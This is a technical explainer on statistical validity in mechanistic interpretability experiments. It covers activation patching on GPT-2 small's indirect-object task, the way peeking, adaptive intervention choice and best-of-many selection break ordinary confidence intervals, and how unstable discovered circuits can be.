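# Anytime-valid confidence bounds for adaptive interpretability experiments

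## Interventions on a model's internals and the choices researchers make along the way

Anytime-valid confidence bounds are statistical limits on an unknown average. Their guarantee holds no matter how often a researcher checks the data or when they stop collecting it. In mechanistic interpretability, the average usually describes how a language model's output changes when someone alters its internals. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines the field as reverse engineering neural networks into algorithms and concepts that people can understand.

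Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing whole models and towards present-day safety work, including investigations of why a model misbehaved. Findings from this work inform decisions, so it matters how certain they are.

### Activation patching on one sentence

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a number called a logit; the higher the logit, the more probable the token. The model computes the logits through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are small units that move information from one position in the text to another. The numbers that a head or any other component outputs while the model processes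 a text are its activations, and one run from text to logits is a forward pass. A researcher with a copy of the model can read every activation and overwrite any of them during a forward pass.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this access to find out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely wrong answer is "John", the subject. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. On a single sentence with a difference of 3.56, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading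 Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

To learn which heads matter, researchers use activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three forward passes:

1. The clean run processes the original sentence, and the researcher saves the activations.
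2. The corrupted run processes a sentence with one crucial change. Here the second "John" becomes "Mary", giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so the logit difference, still computed as "Mary" minus "John", turns negative.
3. The patched run processes the corrupted sentence again, except that at one chosen component the researcher writes in the activation saved from the clean run.

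If the patched output swings back towards "Mary", the chosen component carries information that the model uses for this task. The usual measure of the swing is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each word stands for the logit difference in that run. Take invented figures of 3.5 for the clean run, −3.5 for the corrupted run and 1.4 for the patched run. Recovery is then 4.9 / 7 = 0.7, which means that the one patch restored 70% of the lost behaviour. Some heads push against the right answer and give negative values, and a few patches overshoot 1. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore clips recovery to the range from 0 to 1. A number of this sort, which one intervention on one input yields, is a score.

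*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes activation patching as one of the field's foundational techniques, but its details are less settled. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a sentence, swapping a name in it and adding random noise to the model's representation of that name. Over 500 prompts, the two methods identified different sets of attention heads as important.

### Donor inputs, ablation and circuits

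In the example above, the saved activation comes from the clean version of the corrupted sentence. An interchange intervention is more general, because the activation can come from a donor input that differs from the base input in whatever respect is under test. The researcher runs the model on the base input, replaces a component's activation with the one it had on the donor input, and compares the output with what the proposed explanation predicts. The term is used loosely, and Zhang and Nanda list it as another name for activation patching itself.

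Wang and colleagues did this with four heads that, on their account, steer later heads away from the repeated name. One set of donors swapped the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". This changes where "John" first appears but keeps "John" as the repeated name and "Mary" as the answer. Taking the four heads' activations from these donors lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. When the donors kept the positions but used random other names, the average fell only to 2.45. The four heads evidently pass on both where the repeated name first appeared and which name it was, and the position has the larger effect.

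Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation, the crude version, sets the component's output to 0. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the component's average output as a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average activation over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average kept information about the grammar but not about which name was repeated.

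Researchers can use ablation to test a circuit, a subset of the model's components that supposedly carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before, some suppress that name, and some copy the remaining name to the output. To check the circuit, they mean-ablated every attention head outside it and measured the average logit difference again. The result was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which they report as 87% of its performance. Interpretability experiments typically produce percentages like this one, which are averages over a sample of sentences.

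### Why a fully visible network still needs a sample

These experiments need statistics because nobody can run all the cases, which leaves uncertainty about the results. The network is deterministic, as Asiaee points out, so the same intervention on the same input gives the same score every time. Nothing is hidden, and there is no measurement error.

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, each with two possible orders of the names, and from lists of 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects. If there were 20 places and 20 objects, that makes about 103 million different sentences, of which their 100,000 are roughly one in a thousand. An interchange intervention also needs a donor sentence, and a base sentence and donor can be paired in about 10 quadrillion ways. Researchers must also choose which components to intervene on. A 26-head circuit has 67 million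 subsets of heads, and even in a model as small as GPT-2 small, the 144 heads have more than 10^43. Wang and colleagues wanted to check their circuit with every subset of its heads removed, but this was computationally intractable, so they sampled subsets instead.

A few cases can also mislead. An earlier study had labelled one head in another small model, Pythia-160M, a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked the label on 150 examples from a large text collection and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

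A researcher wants to know the population mean, which is the average score over all the inputs and interventions that the claim is about, weighted by their probability under a stated target distribution, but has only the average over a sample. A confidence interval is a range computed from the sample that is meant to contain the population mean, for example 0.94 to 0.98 around a sample average of 0.96. The "95%" attached to such an interval describes the procedure used to compute it, not the particular range. If many researchers each drew a fresh sample and used the same procedure, the long-run share of their intervals that contain the population mean, called the coverage, would be at least 95%.

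The same idea can be expressed as a test. The null hypothesis is the statement the researcher hopes to rule out, such as "mean recovery is below 0.90". Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, which here would mean reporting a mean recovery of at least 0.90 when the true mean is lower. The error level α is the largest probability of a Type I error that the researcher will accept, often 0.05 by convention.

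An ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only if the researcher fixes the number of runs before seeing any results, draws those runs from the target distribution, and chooses in advance the one claim the interval is for. Researchers often forget these textbook conditions in practice.

### A session, and the choices in it

Suppose a researcher suspects that ten attention heads account for most of a model's performance on the indirect-object task. The first 100 patched sentences give a mean recovery of 0.92, but the lower end of the confidence interval is below 0.90, so the researcher runs 100 more, checks again, and then runs another 100. The low scores seem to cluster on one template, so the researcher adds extra sentences of that form to the next batch. Dropping two of the heads makes little difference, and adding another helps. After a dozen variants, the interval for one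 group of heads lies entirely above 0.90, and the researcher stops and writes up that group.

Researchers make discoveries by looking at results and following them up, which is how Wang and colleagues found their circuit. This isn't cheating, but the session contains three separate kinds of adaptive choice, and each breaks the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval.

The researcher stopped because the result looked good, but each extra look at the data raises the chance that the interval crosses the threshold by luck. This habit is common outside interpretability too. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. A forward pass in a small model takes very little compute, so the temptation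 to run another hundred is, if anything, greater.

**What to intervene on next.** Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that feed those, and so on, so each experiment depended on the result of the last. Their test of the finished circuit shows how much choosing interventions based on earlier results can change the measurements. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then measured the gap in performance between the two. The gap was small for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads. When they built sets greedily, adding one head at a time to widen the gap as much as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The random and greedy sets are different populations of interventions, so an average over both, in whatever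 proportion the search produced, doesn't describe either one.

**Which candidate or claim to report.** When Wang and colleagues disabled the three main heads that copy the name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They kept the eight backup heads whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. When researchers pick the largest of many measured effects, its measured size tends to be too high, because it is usually the largest partly by chance. The same bias arises when they pick the most flattering score or method of corruption after seeing several.

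The three problems need different fixes, so a researcher can solve one and still have another. For example, a bound that stays valid however often the results are checked does not correct for testing 144 heads and reporting the best.

AI agents now make many of these choices. Haklay and colleagues gave a research agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 six published circuits to explain, including the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. In each round the agent read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and specified the next experiments, including activation patching. It also decided when it had enough evidence. Over repeated runs it made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) also picks which internal features to study. According to *Automating Mechanistic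 Interpretability*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the bottleneck had already moved by 2025 from running the experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

### Where the statistical tools come from

The mathematics behind these bounds dates to 1939, when Jean Ville showed that a gambler who plays a fair game and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. The modern methods rest on that result. In 1940 William Feller described researchers on extrasensory perception who kept sampling until they had a significant result. Abraham Wald started sequential analysis, the statistics of data that arrive one at a time, in the 1940s. From the 1960s Herbert Robbins, with Donald Darling, David Siegmund and Tze Leung Lai, developed confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once. According to Ramdas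 and colleagues, these ideas remained niche until about 2017. Interest grew faster in 2019, when several groups proposed the e-value, a measure of evidence that works like a gambler's winnings. By 2024 there were betting tests of whether a classifier's prediction depends on a given concept. Asiaee's 2026 paper is an early application to activation patching and circuits, though it may not be the first.

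## Why an ordinary confidence interval fails in an adaptive experiment

The usual 95% confidence interval for a mean score is the sample average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error measures how far a sample average typically lies from the population mean. It equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, where n is the number of runs. If 100 patched sentences give a mean recovery of 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.015 and the interval runs from about 0.89 to 0.95.

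The multiplier 1.96 comes from a calculation about one sample average at one value of n. In about 95% of samples of that size from the target distribution, the average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the population mean. The calculation does not apply when a researcher computes the interval after 100, 200 and 300 runs and stops as soon as it clears the threshold.

### Checking the result more than once

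*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) identifies two practices that void the guarantee of a fixed-sample test: optional stopping, which means ending an experiment because of the data so far, and optional continuation, which means extending it for the same reason. Statisticians call repeatedly checking results with an ordinary test "peeking".

Doctors running a trial want to stop as soon as one treatment is clearly better, so medical statisticians measured how often ordinary tests err when a trial can stop early. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, considered a trial of two equally effective treatments. The investigators run a 5% significance test at equally spaced points and stop if any test finds a difference. A 95% interval excludes the true value exactly when the matching 5% test rejects it, so his error rates also apply to intervals.

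| Number of looks at the data | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe had published rates of this kind in 1969. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, quotes their figures as 19.4% at 10 looks, 24.8% at 20 and 37.4% at 100, which match Pocock's. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, simulated 10,000 trials of a useless treatment, with a test after every 30 patients up to 300, and similarly found 19% false positives.

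Ten independent tests would produce at least one false rejection 40% of the time. The rate for ten looks is lower because the looks share data. The check at 200 runs reuses the first 100, so its result tends to match the earlier one.

Pocock's figures count errors in both directions. A researcher who stops only when the whole interval is above 0.90 can err in only one direction, which roughly halves the error rates for small numbers of looks, to 2.5% for one look and about 10% for ten. These rates are for the worst case, where the true mean is exactly 0.90. If true recovery were 0.80, the average would soon settle so far below 0.90 that chance would be very unlikely to lift the whole interval above it. But the researcher doesn't know the true mean, so a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

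Many interchange interventions either succeed or fail, and Ludbrook gives separate false-positive rates for data like that. They are lower, at 5.5% for 10 looks and 22.7% for 100, when the investigator tests after every observation. Part of the reason is that an exact two-sided test cannot reject the null hypothesis before the sixth observation, even if all the observations agree, so the first five looks cannot produce a false positive. A researcher who checks after every 100 runs has little of this protection, so Pocock's figures are the better guide.

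An investigator who plans a fixed number of looks at the data can keep the overall error rate at 5% by using a stricter significance threshold at each look. For ten looks, the threshold is 1.07%. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with making this method accessible to doctors. To use it, Pocock wrote, "one must decide in advance how many repeated tests" to perform. Investigators often don't stick to a plan. Of the 40 cancer trials Pocock surveyed, 34 had fixed the number of patients beforehand, but 33 had analysed their results along the way. Investigators from 38 of the trials answered a question about stopping rules, and 22 of those trials had none.

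*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations in which five looks at the data raised the error rate to 14.3%, and points out that extra looks also raise the chance of detecting an effect that exists. That benefit matters when estimating how many published findings will replicate, but it doesn't help a researcher who has promised that a particular claim is false at most 5% of the time.

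### Why endless checking always finds an error

The 100% in Pocock's last row follows from a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm. Let z be the distance between the sample average and the true mean, in standard errors. A 95% interval excludes the true mean whenever z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. At any single sample size this is unlikely, but z wanders as scores come in, and the theorem describes how far it wanders. If the scores are independent draws from one population, then with probability 1, z comes back again and again to values close to

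√(2 log log n),

and to values close to the negative of it, for as long as the experiment runs (log is the natural logarithm). This quantity has no upper limit, so sooner or later z must pass 1.96. A stricter multiplier only postpones the error. With 3 in place of 1.96, the interval at any one sample size would be wrong about 0.3% of the time, and a researcher who never stopped checking would still catch it being wrong.

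The formula grows extremely slowly, reaching 1.96 at about 920 runs and 3 only at about 10^39. This is why 1,000 looks give an error rate of 53% rather than nearly 100%. Real experiments end, so the middle of the table matters more in practice than the last row. But the theorem does show that an interval can't stay valid under unlimited checking if its width is a fixed number of standard errors, because that number has to grow with n.

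### The average itself is biased

Stopping also distorts the average, as a very small experiment shows. Suppose a component has a true success rate of 0.5. A researcher tests it once and, only if it fails, tests it once more. There are three possible outcomes:

- It succeeds at once (probability 1/2), and the sample mean is 1.
- It fails and then succeeds (probability 1/4), and the sample mean is 1/2.
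- It fails twice (probability 1/4), and the sample mean is 0.

The expected sample mean is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.625, although each test had an even chance of success. The mean is biased upward because the researcher stops after a first success but averages a first failure with a second result.

If many researchers did this and pooled their tests, half of the tests would be successes, which is the true rate. On average, each researcher runs 1.5 tests and sees 0.75 successes. The bias appears when each researcher reports a separate average, because the short, lucky experiments then count as much as the longer, unlucky ones.

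Correcting for repeated looks limits how often a researcher wrongly claims an effect, but it does not correct the estimate itself. A larger simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gave the treatment a real effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The simulated investigators looked up to ten times, after every 15 patients in each arm, and used a corrected threshold that kept the false-positive rate at 5%. The average estimate was still 0.45 over all the trials, and 0.53 over those that found a significant effect. A trial could stop at the first look only if its estimate was at least 2.56 × √(2/15), or about 0.93, which is more than two and a half times the true effect.

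Extra tests can also bias an average downwards. Suppose every attention head has a true success rate of 0.5, and a researcher screens each with 10 patches, drops any head with five successes or fewer, and gives the rest another 90 patches. The dropped heads will average about 0.40, because they get no more patches to offset their bad luck, and the heads that stay will average about 0.52. Over all heads, the expected sample mean is 0.44. This rule lowers the mean because it adds data after successes, whereas the rule in the earlier example raised it by adding data after a failure. Most searches also add data after successes, since researchers run more tests on whatever looks promising, so the components they abandon tend to look worse than they are.

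### Interventions drawn towards failures

In all of these examples, the runs came from the right population. The problem is worse when the researcher changes which inputs or interventions to run.

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit for the indirect-object task on the 15 sentence templates that Wang and colleagues used. The circuit succeeds on 95% of sentences from 14 of the templates but on only 50% of those from the fifteenth. If the claim gives every template equal weight, the true success rate is 92%. The researcher notices the failures and devotes a tenth of the runs to the fifteenth template, drawing the other nine tenths evenly from all 15 as before. The expected success rate across these runs is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.878.

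With 100 runs, a typical 95% interval goes from 0.81 to 0.94 and still contains the true value of 0.92. With 10,000 runs, it goes from about 0.872 to 0.884, and it will almost never contain 0.92. More data narrows the interval around the wrong number, so its coverage falls towards zero. Asiaee writes that a plain average over interventions that the researcher chose adaptively "estimates the wrong population".

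Whether this error is on the safe side depends on the claim. Extra failures can only make a circuit look worse, so they don't inflate a claim of high recovery. But if the claim is that removing a head does serious damage, repeatedly adding sentences like those where the damage was greatest inflates the result. Following up successes inflates a recovery claim in the same way.

The choice of interventions can change a score substantially. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a small network that classifies handwritten digits by swapping parts of its internal state between two images and checking whether it still gave the same answer as the original. When each part had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 94% to 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 67% of the time. A researcher who began with mild swaps and moved on to severe ones after a run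 of successes could report almost any average between these figures, depending on when they switched.

The researcher can get a valid answer without avoiding failures by recording how likely each intervention was to be chosen and correcting for it with importance weighting, which gives over-sampled interventions less weight. An ordinary average with an ordinary confidence interval cannot give a valid answer because it lacks this correction.

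### The best of many candidates

Suppose a researcher uses a separate sample to measure the effect of each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. The researcher fixes the sample size in advance, looks at the data once and computes a 95% confidence interval for each head. Each interval is valid, but the chance that at least one misses its true value is 1 − 0.95^144, or about 99.9%.

On average, about seven of the 144 intervals miss. Researchers often run all the heads on the same sentences, so the errors are not independent and the 99.9% figure no longer holds exactly. The expected number of misses is still about seven, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

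Seven misses would do little harm if they fell on heads that nobody wrote about, but researchers report the heads with the largest measured effects, which tend to be overestimates. In the extreme case, all 144 heads have the same true effect and equally wide intervals. The highest average will then be about 2.6 standard errors above the true effect, while its interval extends only 1.96 standard errors below that average. That interval misses the true effect about 97% of the time, even though the researcher computed it correctly. If one head has a much larger true effect than the others, it will have the highest average in nearly every sample, and its interval will be close to valid. Selection causes the most error when the true effects are nearly equal, as they usually are when a researcher compares a dozen variants of one circuit.

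Asiaee calls uncorrected intervals optimistic when a researcher scans many components and picks the best-looking one. Standard corrections widen each interval or require stronger evidence for each claim, so the researcher needs some extra runs.

### Reading a circuit claim off a batch of prompts

Many interpretability results have no confidence interval. The researcher runs a batch of prompts, computes a percentage and compares it with a threshold. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as current practice and measures how often it produces false claims.

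He and colleagues needed cases in which they knew the true success rate, so they built a population of 2,048 pairs of prompts for the indirect-object task, small enough to test in full. The two prompts in a pair differ only in which name they repeat, so they have different correct answers. Each test is an interchange intervention on a set of attention heads at the last token, with the other prompt as the donor. It succeeds if the model then prefers the donor's answer. They used GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. In each model, they took the 14 most influential heads and tested all 16,384 subsets on every pair, which took about 33.6 million interventions. This gave them the exact success rate of each subset.

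They then tested claims they knew to be false. In GPT-2 small, the best set of at most three heads succeeds on 90.5% of the pairs, so the claim that some such set succeeds on more than 91% is false. For the other five models, they used sets of at most two heads. In each repetition, they drew a random batch of pairs, scored every candidate set on that batch (470 sets in GPT-2 small and 106 in each of the others), and asserted the claim if the best observed rate was above the threshold. Across 2,000 repetitions, averaged over the six models, they asserted the false claim 38% of the time with batches of 100 pairs and still 16% of the time with batches of 2,000.

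These errors come from treating an observed percentage as if it had no uncertainty. When the true rate is only slightly below a threshold, the observed rate lands above it almost as often as below. Searching through hundreds of sets explains very little of the error rates, since a binomial calculation for the best set alone gives about 38% for 100 pairs and 17% for 2,000. The best set was usually well ahead of the rest, so the other sets hardly affected the result. Half a percentage point is also a small error, and a reader may not care whether a circuit works 90.5% or 91% of the time. With a gap of several points and 2,000 prompts, false claims would be rare.

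The effect of searching is clearer in a second experiment by He and colleagues. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. They considered 42 candidate sets of hidden units. In one case the best set had a true success rate of 89.5%, so the claim that some set exceeded 90% was false. The table compares the search's error rate with the error rate calculated for a single candidate with the same true success rate.

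| Tests per candidate | False claims, best of 42 sets (He and colleagues) | False claims, one set alone |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 93% | about 56% |
| 100 | 59% | about 39% |
| 1,000 | 32% | about 29% |

With 32 tests each, one of the many mediocre sets usually has a lucky run. By 1,000 tests, most of these sets are out of contention, and the remaining uncertainty is mainly about the best set. But more data doesn't always remove the effect of searching. When He and colleagues put all 42 sets exactly at the threshold, so that the claim was still false, the readout reported it as true essentially every time, even with 1,000 tests per set.

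An ordinary interval would fix the first of these problems but not the second. A researcher who chooses one set in advance, fixes the sample size, and requires the lower end of a 95% interval to clear the threshold will make a false claim about 2.5% of the time. The same rule produces false claims far more often when it is applied to the best of 42 near-equal sets.

### When an ordinary interval still works

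A researcher can watch every score arrive without invalidating the confidence interval, as long as they fix the number of runs beforehand and report whatever interval they get after that many runs. Stopping early is also fine if the reason is unrelated to the scores, such as a time limit on a shared computer.

An interval can be valid even after a messy search. Suppose the researcher from the earlier session settles on one group of heads, then fixes a sample size, draws new sentences from the target distribution, runs that group on them and computes one interval. This requires a second set of runs, but the interval is as valid as if the search had never happened, because the new scores played no part in any of the choices.

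The new sample can be used only once. If the lower end of the interval is 0.89 and the researcher runs another hundred sentences to push it over 0.90, that is optional continuation again. If the researcher swaps one head for another and tests the new group on the same sentences, the researcher is now using those sentences to search for heads.

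## Stating the claim: which score, over which inputs and interventions

A fresh sample gives a valid interval only for an average that the researcher has already defined. "This circuit recovers 96% of the behaviour" leaves open which sentences the figure covers, what the researcher did to the model and how they measured the behaviour. Asiaee fills these gaps by writing every such claim in one form:

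θ = E[Y(X, I)].

Here X is an input drawn from a stated input distribution, I is an intervention drawn from a stated intervention distribution, and Y(X, I) is the score, between 0 and 1, that the intervention yields on that input. E is the average over both distributions, which together form the target distribution. Statisticians call such an exact population quantity an estimand.

For the researcher who suspects that ten attention heads account for most of the model's performance on the indirect-object task, X is a pair of sentences, one clean and one corrupted, with every template and every choice of names equally likely. The intervention I copies the ten heads' activations from the clean run into the corrupted run. Since this is the only intervention, it has probability 1, whereas a claim about typical sets of ten heads would need a distribution over sets. Y is the recovery, and the claim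 is that θ is at least 0.90.

The description of the intervention matters as much as the list of heads. Asiaee restored just three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, left the rest of the model running on the corrupted sentence, and found a mean recovery of 0.964. Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside their 26-head circuit with its average, and the circuit kept only 87% of the model's performance. These results are compatible because the interventions were different.

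### Agreement between a model and a simplified version

Asiaee sorts interpretability claims into two classes. In one, the researcher proposes a simpler object, such as a pruned network or a hand-written causal model, and claims that it responds to interventions as the original does. Asiaee's test case is the handwritten-digit (MNIST) classifier described earlier, which has two hidden layers of 512 units each. One simplified version keeps only the 256 units in the second hidden layer whose activations vary most. A single trial has four steps:

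1. Draw a base image and a donor image.
2. For each of the 256 retained units, decide at random, with probability p, whether to swap it.
3. Run the original network on the base image, but give the chosen units the activations they had on the donor image. Do the same in the simplified network.
4. Record a score of 1 if the two networks now predict different digits, and 0 if they agree.

The mean of this score is the disagreement rate R, and the fidelity is F = 1 − R. The swaps are there because two networks can give the same answers on ordinary images while computing them differently.

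The claim also depends on a rule that matches parts of the simplified network to parts of the original. The rule is obvious when the simplification only drops units, but when it merges several units into one, the researcher has to specify what swapping the merged unit means in the original network. A different rule could give a different fidelity.

### Recovery, and what clipping does to it

In the other class, the claim is that some head, path or circuit causally supports a behaviour, and it concerns only the original network. The usual score is recovery, (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), clipped to [0, 1]. Clipping has a large effect when the denominator is close to zero, as in the last of these four invented sentence pairs.

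| Pair | Clean − corrupted | Patched − corrupted | Ratio | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −8.0 | 0 |

The mean of the raw ratios is −1.4, although the patch worked well on three of the four pairs. The clipped mean is 0.6. If the fourth patch had moved the logit difference by 0.8 in the other direction, the raw mean would be 2.6 and the clipped mean 0.85. Clipping limits the influence of a pair whose two inputs produce nearly the same logit difference, but doesn't remove it.

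Ratios this extreme occur in practice. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) measured how far the same kind of ratio falls from its ideal value of 1 on single sentences in a subject–verb agreement task. For one sentence, a circuit of 31 connections in GPT-2 small came within 0.27 of that value, while some larger circuits missed it by about 80. The worst values usually came from sentences on which the full model's output hardly changed between the clean and corrupted versions, so most of the error came from dividing by that small change, not from the circuit.

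This partly supports Asiaee's defence of clipping, that extreme values often reflect unnatural interventions rather than meaningful effects. But clipping also changes the estimand. Suppose a head's recovery is 0.2 on half the sentences and −0.2 on the other half. The raw mean is 0, but the clipped mean is 0.1, so clipping has created a small positive effect. Near the top of the scale, clipping usually lowers the mean instead, because an overshoot on one sentence can no longer offset a failure on another. So a claim of high recovery is usually conservative, but a claim that a head has a small effect may be an artefact of clipping.

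Wu and colleagues prefer to add up the changes before dividing, which gives little weight to sentences on which the model's behaviour is weak. In the table, this method gives 13.8 / 18.1 = 0.76, or 0.85 if the fourth patch goes the other way. Wang and colleagues' 87% is also a ratio of two averages.

A ratio of averages is not itself the mean of a score, but a threshold claim about it can be put in that form. As long as the average of (clean − corrupted) is positive, the ratio is at least 0.9 exactly when the average of

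(patched − corrupted) − 0.9 × (clean − corrupted)

is at least 0. If the researcher measures behaviour by a difference in probabilities instead of logits, each of the three terms lies between −1 and 1, and the whole expression lies between −2 and 2. Adding 2 and dividing by 4 gives a score between 0 and 1, and the claim becomes θ ≥ 0.5. No clipping is necessary.

### Mild and severe interventions

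In Asiaee's digit experiment, the 256-unit network had a fidelity of 0.990 when each unit had a 0.1 chance of being swapped (about 26 units on average) and 0.689 when the chance was 0.5 (128 units on average). Both figures describe the same simplified network, and each is correct for its own target distribution.

The choice of swaps can also change how two methods compare. Another simplification, which merged units instead of dropping them, had a fidelity of 0.984 under the mild swaps, close to the first network's 0.990. Under the severe swaps its fidelity fell to 0.559, 13 points below the first network's. Testing only mild swaps would have made the two methods look equally good. With p at 0.5, none of the simplified networks could support a claim of 0.90 fidelity.

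Neither mild nor severe swaps are right in general. Under mild swaps, most of the base image's internal state survives, so two networks may agree mainly because little has changed. Severe swaps put the network in a half-and-half state that no real image would produce, so disagreement under them may have little bearing on how it handles real images. Asiaee recommends reporting results for a small family of distributions, from weak to strong.

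The measure of disagreement is another choice. In a third experiment, Asiaee compared three measures: whether the predicted digits differ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' output probabilities, and the straight-line distance between their outputs, with the last two clipped. At swap probabilities up to 0.2, the intervals for the three measures overlapped. This is limited evidence that the measures agree at these lower probabilities, because the intervals were about 0.07 wide and differences of a few points could have gone undetected. At 0.5, fidelity by KL divergence was 0.578, compared with the 67% agreement on predicted digits mentioned earlier, and those two intervals did not overlap.

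### How much scores and circuits vary

A researcher who plans to estimate a mean also needs to know roughly how much individual scores vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 small by intervening on each of the more than 32,000 connections between components, one at a time, for many inputs. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half the mean effect. Because exact measurement is slow, researchers usually estimate these effects from gradients. With one common gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

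Sampling error is manageable for a single connection. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 inputs give a standard error of 5% of the mean. Finding a circuit is harder because the researcher has to rank thousands of connections and keep the top few, and small errors can push many connections across the cutoff.

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to see how much the result depends on the sample. To imitate fresh samples, they drew 100 datasets from the original with replacement, and they ran the whole circuit search on each. They did this for the indirect-object task, subject–verb agreement and a "greater-than" task, in which the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided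 by the number in either, so identical circuits score 1.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The average overlap is 0.561. Two circuits of the same size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight combinations reaches it.

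Average overlap was higher with newly generated datasets (0.790) and with paraphrased prompts (0.799). The difference between resampled and new datasets is strange, since resampling a dataset is supposed to imitate drawing a new one. The circuits' accuracy differed too. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, the circuit's answer disagreed with the full model's 66% of the time under the bootstrap and 15% of the time with new datasets. Something other than sampling probably differed between the two set-ups, so 0.561 is only a rough guide to how much sampling matters.

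The search settings also had a large effect. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on the greater-than task in the Instruct model. Six produced circuits with error rates of 19% or 20%, but the overlap of those circuits with a typical one ranged from 0.09 to 1. In GPT-2 small, the circuit also changed with the amount of noise they used to corrupt the input, which is another reason to state the corruption as part of the claim.

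Two follow-ups from 2026 examine where this instability comes from. Wu and colleagues trace part of it to how connections are scored. Their method changes the input step by step from corrupted to clean and weights each activation's gradient at each step by how far that activation moved. Across four models, circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as with the earlier gradient method, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful to the full model.

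Wu and colleagues also found that sentences with different grammar can use different circuits for what people would call one task. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. In one example, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one, but with only the circuit found on a sentence with a different structure, it gave the wrong form a probability 0.22 higher. A mean over several templates is still a well-defined estimand, but it may average over several mechanisms, and it gives no guarantee for templates outside the list.

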